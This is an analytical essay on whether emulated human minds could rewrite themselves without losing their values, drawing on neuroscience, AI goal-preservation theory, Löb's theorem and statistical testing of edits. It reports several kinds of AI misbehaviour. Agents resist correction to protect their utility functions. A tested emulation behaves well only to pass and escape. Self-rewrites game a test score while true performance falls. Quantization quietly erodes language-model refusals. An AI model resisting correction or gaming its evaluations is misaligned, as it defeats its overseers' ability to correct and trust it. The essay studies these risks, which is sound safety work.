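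Living circuits that work normally in ordinary conditions can also respond differently to stress. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, bathed the stomach and heart circuits of crabs in increasingly acidic or alkaline fluid. The rhythms generally held up between pH 6.1 and 8.8, roughly a 500-fold range of acidity. All 15 heart circuits worked normally at the usual pH of 7.8, but six faltered at pH 5.5, while three kept a normal rhythm in every condition. The researchers consider it almost certain that the circuits had different underlying settings, though they did not measure them. Some of the variation was already visible at normal pH, since heart circuits that were slow then tended to be slow in strong acid too.

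Testing one kind of stress at a time may not expose a weakness. In Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, the stomach rhythm looked much the same in cool fluid whether the fluid was normal, acidic or alkaline. Once the fluid was warmed to 23°C, none of the 15 circuits in normal fluid had faltered, but two of eight in acidic fluid and two of six in alkaline fluid had. A rewritten mind, too, might keep its temper when it was either lonely or short of money, but lose it when it was both.

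These results support robustness because a circuit can work without having every parameter exactly right. For the same reason, circuits that behave alike can have hidden differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, so many combinations of parameter values produce the same output. Alonso and Marder's model has 45 parameters that vary with temperature. Matching 15 features of a rhythm at one temperature cannot fix all 45, and those left free may affect how the circuit behaves at higher temperatures.

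Many changes can still disrupt a robust circuit. Nearly 98 percent of the combinations that Prinz and colleagues tried failed to give a natural rhythm, so the settings have to suit one another. A 2025 modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the pyloric rhythm survived changes in connection strengths better than changes in the neurons' electrical properties. If that held for human brains, simplifying the neurons might be more dangerous than its place near the safe end of the ranking suggests.

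A stomach rhythm is very different from a value. These circuits mostly failed by falling silent or losing their order, which anyone would notice, but a mind that had lost its loyalty might keep talking and acting normally. Still, people face conditions that correspond to heat and acid, such as grief, fear, exhaustion or a very large bribe, and under them they find out how firmly they hold their values.

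### What compression does to artificial networks

The closest measured case is the compression of artificial neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Engineers compress them by pruning (removing connections), quantization (storing each connection strength with fewer digits), or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one). Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantized versions of six small language models. In nine of them, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Milder quantization changed little. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that the effect depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors, and that one model became more likely to refuse.

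Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reports that up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Answers with high uncertainty before quantization changed most often.

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared all three methods in *UniComp*. They found that how well a compressed model kept its general abilities predicted its scores for ethics and truthfulness, but not for safety, fairness or privacy. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a distilled model can keep its average score but lose the ability to tell when it should not answer. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that image classifiers got worse at rare cases after pruning.

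The comparison is limited because the refusals that engineers train into language models may have little in common with commitments that a person would defend. Most of these models were also small, and standard compression is not specifically designed to protect refusals.

### Hesitation, boredom and guilt

An emulated mind trying to save computation would notice that it spends a lot of time in states that seem to produce nothing, most clearly hesitation. The subthalamic nucleus delays action when options conflict, and every delay uses computation. Suppose the thought of a bribe starts to influence a decision after 0.2 seconds, and the thought of the friend it would hurt after 0.6 seconds. A mind that waits 0.8 seconds takes both into account. If a rewrite shortens the wait to 0.4 seconds, the mind decides twice as fast, and most decisions are no worse because nothing important arrives late.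 But when it is offered the bribe, it accepts before its loyalty has had any influence, though it may be horrified half a second later.

Boredom seems even more wasteful, since an upload that never tired of checking invoices would be worth more to an employer than one that wanted to stop. But boredom is also part of what sends people back to the other things they care about. Mr. B. never tired of Johnny Cash, and he left his old favourites alone for as long as his stimulators were running. An upload that could not get bored might sincerely say that it loved music, its garden and its brother, but spend the next century on invoices because it never felt the urge to stop. Some people would still be glad to be less easily bored. A chess player, for example, might want the patience to study endgames all day without wanting to study them for ever.

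Guilt comes after the deed and cannot undo it, so an engineer might think it safe to remove. Its use lies partly in what the person learns from it. Suppose a betrayal brings a gain worth 1 and guilt worth −3, so the person has come to expect −2 from betraying anyone. A rewrite removes the guilt. The expectation is still −2, and the person goes on refusing as before. Then one day they give in, perhaps because they are tired, and the result is +1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation rises to

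−2 + 0.2 × (1 − (−2)) = −1.4

After further lapses it rises to −0.92, −0.54 and −0.23, and after the fifth it is just above zero, so betrayal looks worthwhile. The rewrite changed no choices when it was made, and each later step was ordinary learning. Guilt also leads people to apologise and make amends, which a person without it might never think of doing.

A mind need not keep all its guilt. A man who still winces about a toy he broke when he was six might gladly lose that guilt. But an engineer may be unable to reduce it without reducing the man's other guilt too. In the example, halving all guilt would leave a betrayal worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the man would still learn to avoid it. Cutting guilt to a quarter would make a betrayal worth 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, so he would learn to repeat it.

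## Would an emulated mind protect its goals, and could it prove they were safe?

An emulated mind that rewrites itself uses its values to decide what to change, and those changes might damage the same values. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost any system that pursues goals will protect its utility function, the rule it uses to score possible outcomes. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops the argument. Both papers are about artificial agents, but their reasoning doesn't depend on how an agent came to exist, so it would also apply to an emulated mind.

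### The argument for goal preservation

The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has final goals, things it wants for their own sake, and some of them concern the future.
2. Its later self will be able to help or hinder those goals.
3. Its later self will act on whatever goals it has by then.
4. The agent can tell whether a change to itself would alter its goals.
5. It judges the change by the goals it has now.

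So the agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Suppose a rewrite would halve an emulated woman's running costs but leave her indifferent to her brother. Her later self would not object to the change, but the woman deciding now wants her brother looked after next year, and a later self who does not care about him probably won't look after him.

The reason applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent changes its plans as it learns more. Stronger reasons can also outweigh it. Bostrom adds that software agents may care more about keeping their goals than about surviving. An emulation that wanted its brother looked after might accept deletion if a copy with the same wish carried on.

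Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. In one, it wants to win trust, for example by making the keeping of contracts a final goal and letting a lender inspect its code. In another, other people care what its goals are, and it wants to please or annoy them. In a third, it has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

The remaining exception concerns storage, and it matters most for rewrites aimed at efficiency. If part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process and will rarely make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. Suppose an emulated woman would refuse to inform on her neighbours under a dictatorship. The circuits behind this refusal use 1 unit of computing a year, and she puts the chance of needing them in any year at 1 in 1,000. If she thinks informing would be as bad as losing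 500 units, her expected loss from deleting the refusal is 0.5 units a year, so she comes out ahead by deleting it. If she thinks it would be as bad as losing 5,000, the expected loss is 5 units a year and she keeps it. An agent can therefore follow the logic of goal preservation perfectly and still discard a value to save resources. This would not count as value drift, because her earlier self chose the deletion, but she could still end up informing on her neighbours.

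### Where a human mind does not fit

People try to protect their values. Parkinson's patients in Cleveland could readily name the traits they most feared losing to surgery, and the nobleman in Parfit's example drew up a legal document because he expected his values to change by middle age. But the argument does not fit human minds well, because they have no written list of final goals to copy from one version to the next. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are. An emulation would have the same problem. It could read the strength of every connection in its brain without knowing which ones made it loyal, so it often could not tell whether a rewrite would change its goals.

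Its preferences would also conflict. Some might run in a loop, like those of the woman who picked Lisbon over Rome, Rome over Oslo and Oslo over Lisbon. No utility function can represent such a loop, so she would have to reverse at least one preference to fit one, and her preferences don't determine which. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions, but clarifying hers would change what she wants. She may also have little reason to do it. Bostrom notes that inconsistency does an agent little harm unless somebody is around to exploit it.

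People sometimes want their values to change, too. A man who does not much like children may decide to have one, knowing that he will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that the man may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or that he may want the experience of being a father and accept the change of goals that comes with it. In both cases he judges the change by a goal he has now, so the argument still holds, but it is much less useful for predicting which changes he will resist. An emulation with human motives would probably defend some commitments fiercely and give up others without much thought.

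### Judging tomorrow by today's values

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent leaves its utility function alone. In their model, each action has two parts: the agent does something in the world, and it picks the utility function it will have at the next step. It can pick any function it likes. The function gives each step a score u between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the score by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so that the future is worth

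u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If every score is the same, this adds up to u/(1 − γ).

Suppose an emulated woman's only goal is to spend time with her brother, and her current utility function gives her days an average score of 0.6. She can adopt a new utility function that gives every day a score of 1 whatever happens. She would then have no reason to visit him and would stop. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, whether she adopts it depends on how she calculates the total value of her future days.

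| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects her later self to | Future worth if she changes | Future worth if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function she will have by then | Follow her present plans | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Her present utility function | Follow her present plans | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Her present utility function | Follow the new utility function | 0 | 6 |

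The hedonistic agent makes the change, and the ignorant agent might make it by accident because she sees no difference between the two options. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations its own choices lead to. It could still rewrite itself to run faster if the faster version acted just as well.

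People seem to be a mixture of these types. The man in Tübingen who asked for a higher voltage was thinking about how happy he would feel, much like the hedonistic agent. But most parents would refuse a drug that made them perfectly content to lose their children. An upload would inherit this mixture, and rewriting its own substrate could shift the balance.

The theorem shows that a realistic agent will not tamper with its utility function, but the agent might still tamper with the information that the function receives. For example, an emulation in a virtual house could still love its brother but arrange visits from a convincing imitation of him. Everitt and colleagues mention this limit and deal with it elsewhere.

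Protecting one's values too well also causes problems. If an agent's utility function is supposed to improve as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to switch the learning off, because every future revision is a mistake by its present standards. An emulated twenty-year-old who reasoned this way would keep the values of a twenty-year-old forever. The realistic agent also resists correction by others, even when its utility function was wrong from the start. Such resistance can have very bad results, as it did for the Brisbane patient who refused to let his doctors adjust his stimulator.

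### Why a mind cannot simply trust its own proofs

The realistic agent in this model knows what each change would lead its later self to do. An actual mind could not work that out decision by decision, especially if the rewrite made it faster or smarter. It would need some general reason to trust its later self. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this requirement to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who studied it in 2013. In the paper's terms, a property "tiles" if an agent that has it does not want to change it, so that it repeats from one version of the agent to the next like a pattern of tiles.

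A cautious mind might try to get this trust from mathematical proof, and it then runs into what researchers call the Löbian obstacle:

1. The mind accepts a rewrite only if it can prove that the result will be safe, meaning that it will serve the mind's values.
2. Its rewritten self will follow the same rule and use the same proof system.
3. The mind cannot foresee what its rewritten self will do. It knows only that its rewritten self will first prove each action safe.
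4. To accept the rewrite, the mind must therefore be able to reason from "my proof system can prove that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", whatever the action is.
5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a proof system can establish this link for a statement only if it can already prove the statement.

*Tiling Agents*, an online reference entry, describes this trust as a formal proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true. Löb's theorem makes such a proof unavailable as a general rule. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the derivation, which assumes that the system trusts itself about φ. This means it can prove □φ → φ, where □φ stands for "the system can prove φ".

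1. The system can construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ is true".
2. If ψ is provable, the system can prove □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ means. It can also prove □ψ, by checking the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of φ. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove □ψ → □φ.
3. The system trusts itself about φ, so it can go one step further and prove □ψ → φ.
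4. But that is exactly what ψ means, so the system has just proved ψ.
5. Having proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ.
6. From steps 3 and 5 it follows that φ.

The derivation works for any statement φ. If the system assumed that everything it proves is true, it could prove that 2 + 2 = 5, or that deleting one's love for one's brother is safe. A mind that relied on such a system could prove any rewrite safe, but without that assumption it could not approve even a trivial rewrite by this method.

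The trust that causes this problem appears in standard logics of knowledge as the seemingly harmless axiom that whatever a person knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once the person can also think about self-referential sentences. Since people obviously can, Ahrenbach concludes that these logics do not describe human knowledge.

### Ways round the obstacle

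A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the mind could use the stronger system itself and give its rewritten self the weaker one. But each version could then prove less than the last, which a mind planning thousands of rewrites would not want.

The mind could also prove something about each particular rewrite instead of making general claims. Programmers already prove that specific pieces of software will never do certain things, and they don't need a theory of self-trust to do it. This works well as long as the mind can understand the new code in detail. It helps much less if the rewritten mind will make further rewrites that its predecessor could not follow.

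*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the new version might be forbidden to act and only look for proofs, which the original would then check. For a machine rewriting its own code, this could mean putting some parts off limits. A comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, a research proposal, favours a "fixed meta level" in the learning process that never changes while everything else improves. An emulation could easily lock part of its brain, but it would have to know which part, and lesion studies have not found a network that holds a person's moral commitments. The locked part would also still depend on signals from the rest.

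Other researchers change the logic. Ahrenbach traces the theorem to four ingredients, including the ability to form self-referential sentences and the assumption that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach proposes two logics that relax the usual axioms enough to block the derivation.

The most promising solution may be to stop demanding certainty. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a related suggestion about heuristic estimators, which are procedures that weigh arguments and revise their estimates when given new arguments. If such a procedure learns that a good argument for some conclusion exists, it could plausibly raise its estimate without being given the argument itself. Löb's theorem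 does not seem to prevent this, because an estimate, unlike a proof, is open to correction.

Demski and colleagues used this opening to prove first results. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. It can choose now any outward behaviour that modifying itself later would produce, and achieve the same result, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this version unsatisfying because a single calculation determines all of the agent's behaviour and no earlier self has to trust a later one.

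A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers the agent a red and a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, and offers them again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent suspects that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again and miss the better prize. An agent like this might well want to modify itself. To prove that it wouldn't, Demski and colleagues had to assume that such traps never arise, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then set out narrower assumptions to replace it.

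These early results also assume that the agent knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends them to agents that learn from experience, and shows that under certain conditions the average advantage they see in modifying themselves shrinks to zero over time. Such agents could still make mistakes along the way, and for a mind that can delete part of itself, a single mistake might be enough to destroy its values. *Coherent Care* is an essay written in preparation for a further theorem.

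Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour and never on how it thinks. But an emulation that pays for its computing does worse if its thinking uses more of it, even if it behaves identically. The theorems therefore don't cover an emulation trying to cut its computing costs, which is the situation in which it would have most reason to rewrite itself.

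### What an emulation has instead of a utility function

An emulated person could not prove that their values would survive a rewrite, because they would have neither a precise statement of those values nor a design they could reason about. In a talk called *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", which is code so tangled that nobody can safely change one part alone.

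Some rewrites, though, require no statement of the person's values. An exact replacement for a circuit preserves whatever the old one contributed to those values, so engineers would only need to prove that the match is exact. The proof concerns two particular circuits, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out. This approach could cover much of the safest work, such as running the same model neurons on faster code, but not leaving out a hormone or deleting quiet connections, because the match would no longer be exact.

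Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can perfectly sort good rewrites from bad ones. Suppose a checking program always reaches a verdict and accepts a rewrite exactly when it is a real improvement. Someone could then write a version of the mind that runs the checking program on itself, performs badly if the program accepts it, and performs well if the program rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. Letting the checking program make random choices does not help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

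An emulation has no motive to write anything so perverse, and it could settle for a check that rejected everything doubtful, even if that meant missing some improvements. Another of the team's results is more worrying in practice. If the length of each test and the number of possible rewrites are both limited, a program can reliably find a rewrite that raises the test score. But Moser and colleagues constructed a series of rewrites in which every step raised the test score and lowered the true one. An emulation could get steadily better at a one-hour test of patience while getting worse at staying patient for a year.

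People get by without proving anything about themselves, but the usual argument is that an emulation would need proofs because it would make so many changes. If it planned 5,000 independent rewrites and wanted a 99 percent chance that none of them damaged its values, each could have a risk of only about one in 500,000. Careful human judgement is rarely that reliable, so an emulation that relied on it would have to make far fewer rewrites or accept much more risk. It could partly compensate by keeping saved copies of itself and comparing its behaviour with theirs, which would let it catch some errors after making them.

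### Could emulations improve themselves safely?

Pessimists argue that nobody can hold something constant without understanding it. Because we have no theory of what human preferences are, they say, emulations would have to leave themselves almost unimproved or let their values drift. They add that drift does not correct itself. A mind whose values have shifted slightly will protect the new values, and the next shift will start from there. Over many steps, the values move further from the original, even if no single step looks alarming.

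The dilemma is strongest for rewrites meant to make a mind more intelligent, because they have to change how it thinks. It is weaker for rewrites that only save computation, because an exact replacement can still be an improvement and requires no theory of preference. The mind could also correct drift. In the earlier example of 10,000 tiny rewrites, random shifts typically added up to about the smallest noticeable amount. If the mind undoes just 1 percent of the accumulated shift after every rewrite, the total levels off at about 0.07 of that amount. If all the shifts are in the same direction, the same correction limits the total to about the smallest noticeable amount, instead of a hundred times as much.

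Pessimists can answer that the mind would need to measure shifts too small to notice and want to undo them. It might detect such shifts by comparing itself with a saved copy over enough trials. Wanting to undo them is harder to guarantee, since a changed mind may sincerely prefer its new values (whether its approval would justify the change is a separate question). Some drift may be tolerable, as it is in an ordinary lifetime, but people don't make thousands of deliberate changes to their brains.

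Salamon and Shulman take a middle position. They think a world of emulations would soon change, because emulated researchers could design new kinds of AI faster than biological researchers could, successful variations could spread by copying, and competition could eliminate traits that did not help anyone earn a living. Salamon warned that once people start editing emulated brains, the results "can become inhuman fast". But Salamon thought emulation would probably help overall, because emulated people would start with familiar human values and could use their speed to prepare. If a group with a four-year lead over its rivals ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety.

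They would probably not be the same people by the end. Nobody has lived for even 200 years, and 4,000 years of ordinary learning might change a person's values more than a few careful rewrites would. Salamon suggested that an emulation could limit this drift by saving a copy of itself on a good day and going back to it later. Salamon also pointed out that a tyrant could use the same method, with "Big Brother" restarting people from saved copies to keep their goals as he wanted them.

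In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a strategy he calls augmentation, which starts with a creature that already has good motives and makes it more intelligent. *Superintelligence 14*, the notes for an online reading group, contrasts this with designing good motives from scratch. Augmentation is attractive because an emulation already has human values, so nobody has to write them down. Some readers in the group replied that brain injuries can transform a person's character, that extra abilities might upset whatever keeps a mind under control, and that small errors in the simulation could add up. One of them thought an engineered mind might be a safer starting point, since its designers could trace how its values worked. Bostrom had warned in 2012 that an emulation's values could easily become corrupted during uploading or later enhancement.

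The patient cases described earlier only partly support these worries. Stimulation and drugs often disturbed people's urges, moods and restraint, but there was much less evidence that they changed the values people held on reflection. Augmentation might therefore be more likely to produce a decent person who acts badly than a person with new ideals. That would still be dangerous if the person had become extremely powerful, but a mind that kept its old ideals would have a reason to report the problem and accept help.

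On the most hopeful view, emulation is close to the only way to get a powerful mind that shares a particular person's values. If someone's values are about as complicated as their whole mind, the surest way to find out what they would want is to run that mind. A faster copy of a decent person would probably still care about the original and about most of the same things. It could also become more capable without rewriting itself, by building tools it understood. For example, an emulated accountant who needs to add faster could write a calculator program instead of changing her own neural circuits.

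Optimists admit that such tools have limits, and that emulations will eventually need to improve their own thinking and will face the problem of trusting their successors. They hope that by then emulated researchers will have had enough time to solve it. The best objection is that a company willing to abandon human ways of thinking could build much cheaper or cleverer minds, and emulations that refused to follow might lose their work to them. Laws against reckless modification or a head start for careful emulations could reduce this competitive pressure, but either would have to come before the less careful ones had taken over most of the work.

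## How could an emulated mind test a rewrite before keeping it?

An emulated mind that cannot prove a rewrite safe could still test it by editing a copy of itself, putting the copy and the original through the same day, and comparing them. If the copy turned out badly, the original would still be there. Patients have to try a treatment on the only brain they have, and nobody can find out how they would have been without it.

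### Running the old and new versions side by side

A careful trial might go like this:

1. The mind saves its complete state.
2. It makes two copies from the saved state and applies the rewrite to one of them.
3. It puts both copies through the same situation, stops them, and starts the next situation with two fresh copies.
4. The unedited mind looks at the results and decides whether to adopt the rewrite.

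Fresh copies matter because a mind that had taken 500 tests would be tired, practised and probably suspicious. A fresh copy, unlike Ruth in her second interview, would not remember earlier tests.

If the model includes the brain's random noise, even two unedited copies would sometimes choose differently, so the mind also has to compare unedited copies with each other. If two unedited copies order different dinners in 3 percent of runs, a 3 percent difference between an edited copy and the original is no evidence that the edit changed its choices. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, similarly suggest using alternative models as reference points. They also recommend checking that each test gives consistent results, for instance by splitting it into halves and comparing the scores.

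If the unedited mind decides, nobody has to judge a rewrite using values that the rewrite may have altered. The Dutch doctors had the same aim when they asked their patient to choose with his stimulation off. Leaving the decision to the unedited mind also avoids what happened in Brisbane, because the edited copy never has the authority to refuse to go back. But the unedited mind may want the savings badly enough to overlook a warning.

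The saved copy has to include the whole emulation, because an emulation has no separate file of its values. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post, mentions that a large mind could store such a file using very few resources. The emulation would also have to protect the copy, because an intruder who altered it would alter the standard by which the mind checked itself. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

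### What a thousand unchanged choices show

Suppose a rewrite changes a fraction p of a mind's choices. The chance that n independent tests all miss the change is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate of changed choices were 0.3 percent, 1,000 tests would turn up none about 5 percent of the time. So if 1,000 tests turn up no changed choice, the mind can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. Surgeons use the same reasoning for complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised them that after n operations without a complication, the maximum risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

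At the upper limit of 0.3 percent, a mind that makes 200 choices a day would make about four changed choices a week. The true rate is probably lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.04 percent here.

Suppose the mind adopts 100 rewrites that each passed 1,000 tests but changed 0.3 percent of its choices. If the changes added up instead of cancelling out, 0.997^100, or about 74 percent, of its choices would be unchanged. Up to about 26 percent could have changed without any test detecting a change.

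Whether this could really happen depends on what the mind did with rewrites that failed. A rewrite that changes 0.3 percent of choices has only a 5 percent chance of passing, so 100 of them would almost never pass in a row. If the mind wrote exactly 100 rewrites and tested each on fresh situations, the chance of their all passing would be about

exp(−1000 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀))

This falls to 5 percent when the rates add up to 0.3 percent, so the 95 percent limit for all 100 rewrites together is still 0.3 percent. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining many worst-case limits gives a figure far more pessimistic than 95 percent confidence requires.

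But a mind trying to become more efficient would probably test many rewrites and keep whichever passed. If it tried 2,000 that each changed 0.3 percent of its choices, about 100 would pass by luck, and adopting those would change 26 percent of its choices. The mind has to keep a record of the 1,900 failures, because they are a sign that the passes might be luck. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining test results with whatever else is known, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". By that reasoning, if 19 out of 20 similar rewrites have failed, a mind should distrust the one that passed.

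These calculations also assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations the mind will face. Testing its choices from a thousand restaurant menus would reveal very little about its loyalty. Rare situations remain a problem even in a good sample, because it takes 30,000 tests to bring the limit down to one choice in 10,000.

### Measuring from the original

Suppose each rewrite shortens the mind's pause before acting by 0.5 percent, and the mind's tests can detect only changes of 5 percent or more. If it compares each version only with the previous one, every rewrite passes, and after 100 rewrites the pause is 39 percent shorter. If it compares each version with the original, it detects the change at the eleventh rewrite.

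The same goes for choices. If 100 rewrites had together changed 26 percent of the mind's choices, a single comparison with the original in 1,000 situations would show about 260 differences. If it showed none, the 0.3 percent limit would apply to the total change from all the rewrites, regardless of how many there were or how the mind chose them, as long as the mind had not seen those situations before.

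Minds also change through experience. By its hundredth rewrite, the mind may have made new friends and dropped old opinions, and a comparison with the saved original would mix these changes up with the effects of the rewrites. To separate them, it could load the saved original, apply all 100 rewrites at once, and compare the result with an untouched copy. This would still miss any change that needs experience to develop, as when a man who feels no guilt slowly learns that he can gain from betraying people. To catch those changes, the mind would have to let an unedited copy live through the same years. That copy would be the control group that the Oslo and Cleveland studies lacked, but it would take more computation to run than the edited mind, and their experiences would diverge as soon as they acted differently.

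It also matters which version of the mind serves as the original for comparison. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body would itself change a person's personality, desires and goals. They suggest giving the first set of tests immediately after uploading, before such changes confuse the comparison.

### What to test

Before their brain procedures, the Cleveland patients named the traits they most feared losing. An emulated mind could do the same before a rewrite, and also list things it would refuse to do. Its friends could help catch changes these lists missed by spending an evening with the edited copy and another with an unedited one, without knowing which was which. No patient's family has been able to make that comparison. If a brother picked out the edited copy in 15 of 20 such pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 2 percent.

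Ordinary psychological tests would also help. Linssen and Koene list many, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how well people adapt when the rule for a right answer changes. People with vmPFC damage often struggle with this. The aim is to match earlier results rather than score highly, so a dyslexic person's emulation should still be dyslexic. Recording response times could also show whether the emulation pauses for less time before answering. Linssen and Koene regard a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

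An emulation should test its edited copy under several kinds of stress at once, for example by having someone offer it a bribe while it is lonely, tired and short of money. The patients with STN stimulators and the crab circuits showed that calm questions, or one kind of stress at a time, would not be enough. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes staging situations like these and directly observing the emulation's software. Observation might reveal that the copy thought of a friend barely in time to stop a betrayal, which nobody could tell from its choice alone.

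Some tests would have to be long, because mania after brain stimulation and compulsive behaviour on dopamine agonists can take months or years to appear. With enough computing power, a copy running at a thousand times normal speed could finish a year-long test in under nine hours. But its biological friends could not interact with it normally at that speed, so a fast trial would be a poor test of how it treated them.

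The edited copy may also have its own reasons for wanting to pass. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers test her values before releasing her. Emma could behave well just to get out, so her makers trick her into thinking she has already escaped. A mind testing itself would face a milder version of this problem, because an edited copy that liked being alive would prefer not to fail. The mind could at least avoid telling either copy which one had the rewrite.

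### Gandhi and the pills

A mind might run all these tests honestly and still go wrong if each rewrite changed how much further change it would accept. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes this problem in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In his example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into a murderer, but he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to kill, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

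The original Gandhi might be willing to take five of these pills and no more. But after five, he has only 95 percent of his original pacifism, and 90 percent now seems fine to him. If every version of him is comfortable with a further drop of five points, Gandhi eventually becomes violent without any version making a choice he found unacceptable.

A Gandhi would do better if each version knew exactly what his successors would do. A Gandhi with 6 percent of his pacifism left would refuse another pill, because the next version would keep taking pills until he reached zero, a loss of six points. By the same reasoning, so would the Gandhis at 12, 18 and every other multiple of six. The original would take four pills and stop at 96, knowing that a fifth would lead to 90. But if the Gandhi at 96 turned out to be slightly more relaxed than predicted, he would take the fifth pill. An emulation could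 rarely predict its later selves accurately enough to prevent this.

Rewrites meant to save computation might accidentally make a mind more tolerant of further change. Accumbens stimulation may have had that effect on the patients who became generally more careless. An emulation could guard against this by waking its saved original and asking whether to go on, just as the original Gandhi would refuse the sixth pill. This doesn't help if the current version is free to ignore the answer.

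### Fixing a limit, and finding someone to enforce it

Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a line that people agree in advance to defend even if its exact position is arbitrary. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills. If he did not trust himself, he could give a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he took a sixth. An emulated mind might decide before its first rewrite that no version may differ from the saved original in more than 5 of 1,000 test choices. It could test only a copy of the saved original with all the rewrites applied, so that ordinary learning would not count toward the limit.

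Such a limit stops slow drift because it stays fixed as the mind changes. But it treats all choices alike, and the five that changed might be the five the person cared about most. The Gandhi at 95 would also gladly set a new fence at 90. An oath may not hold him, since a rewrite could also weaken his respect for oaths. The mind would be safer if somebody else held the password needed to change its code.

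Friends and relatives could help test a rewrite, because they noticed changes that patients missed. But they have their own interests, as the Brisbane patient's wife did. Friends also change over the years, and emulated friends might be rewriting themselves at the same time.

The mind could use its saved original as an unchanging judge, waking a fresh copy for each decision, showing it the evidence and switching it off afterwards. Shulman suggests similarly replacing emulated police and officials with fresh copies of the same saved state before their loyalties can drift. But a judge saved twenty years ago would need a briefing on everything it had missed, and if the current version writes that briefing, it can slant the account. For enforcing treaties between rival states, Shulman proposes joint teams of inspectors supplied by each side, with every member able to raise the alarm independently.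 A mind could likewise have a brother and a rival each prepare a briefing for the saved original.

### The copies that tests use up

If a mind tests 100 rewrites in 1,000 situations each, using fresh copies of the old and new versions every time, it starts and stops 200,000 copies of a person. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, the principle is that people should assume an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. If pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel, a test that convinces an emulated man that his brother has died is surely worse.

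Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers plausibly wrong her. At least three could occur when a mind tests itself: destroying copies, making them suffer in stress tests, and deceiving them about where they are. The makers cannot make up for these wrongs by giving the final Emma a pleasant life, because benefiting her does not repair wrongs done to someone else.

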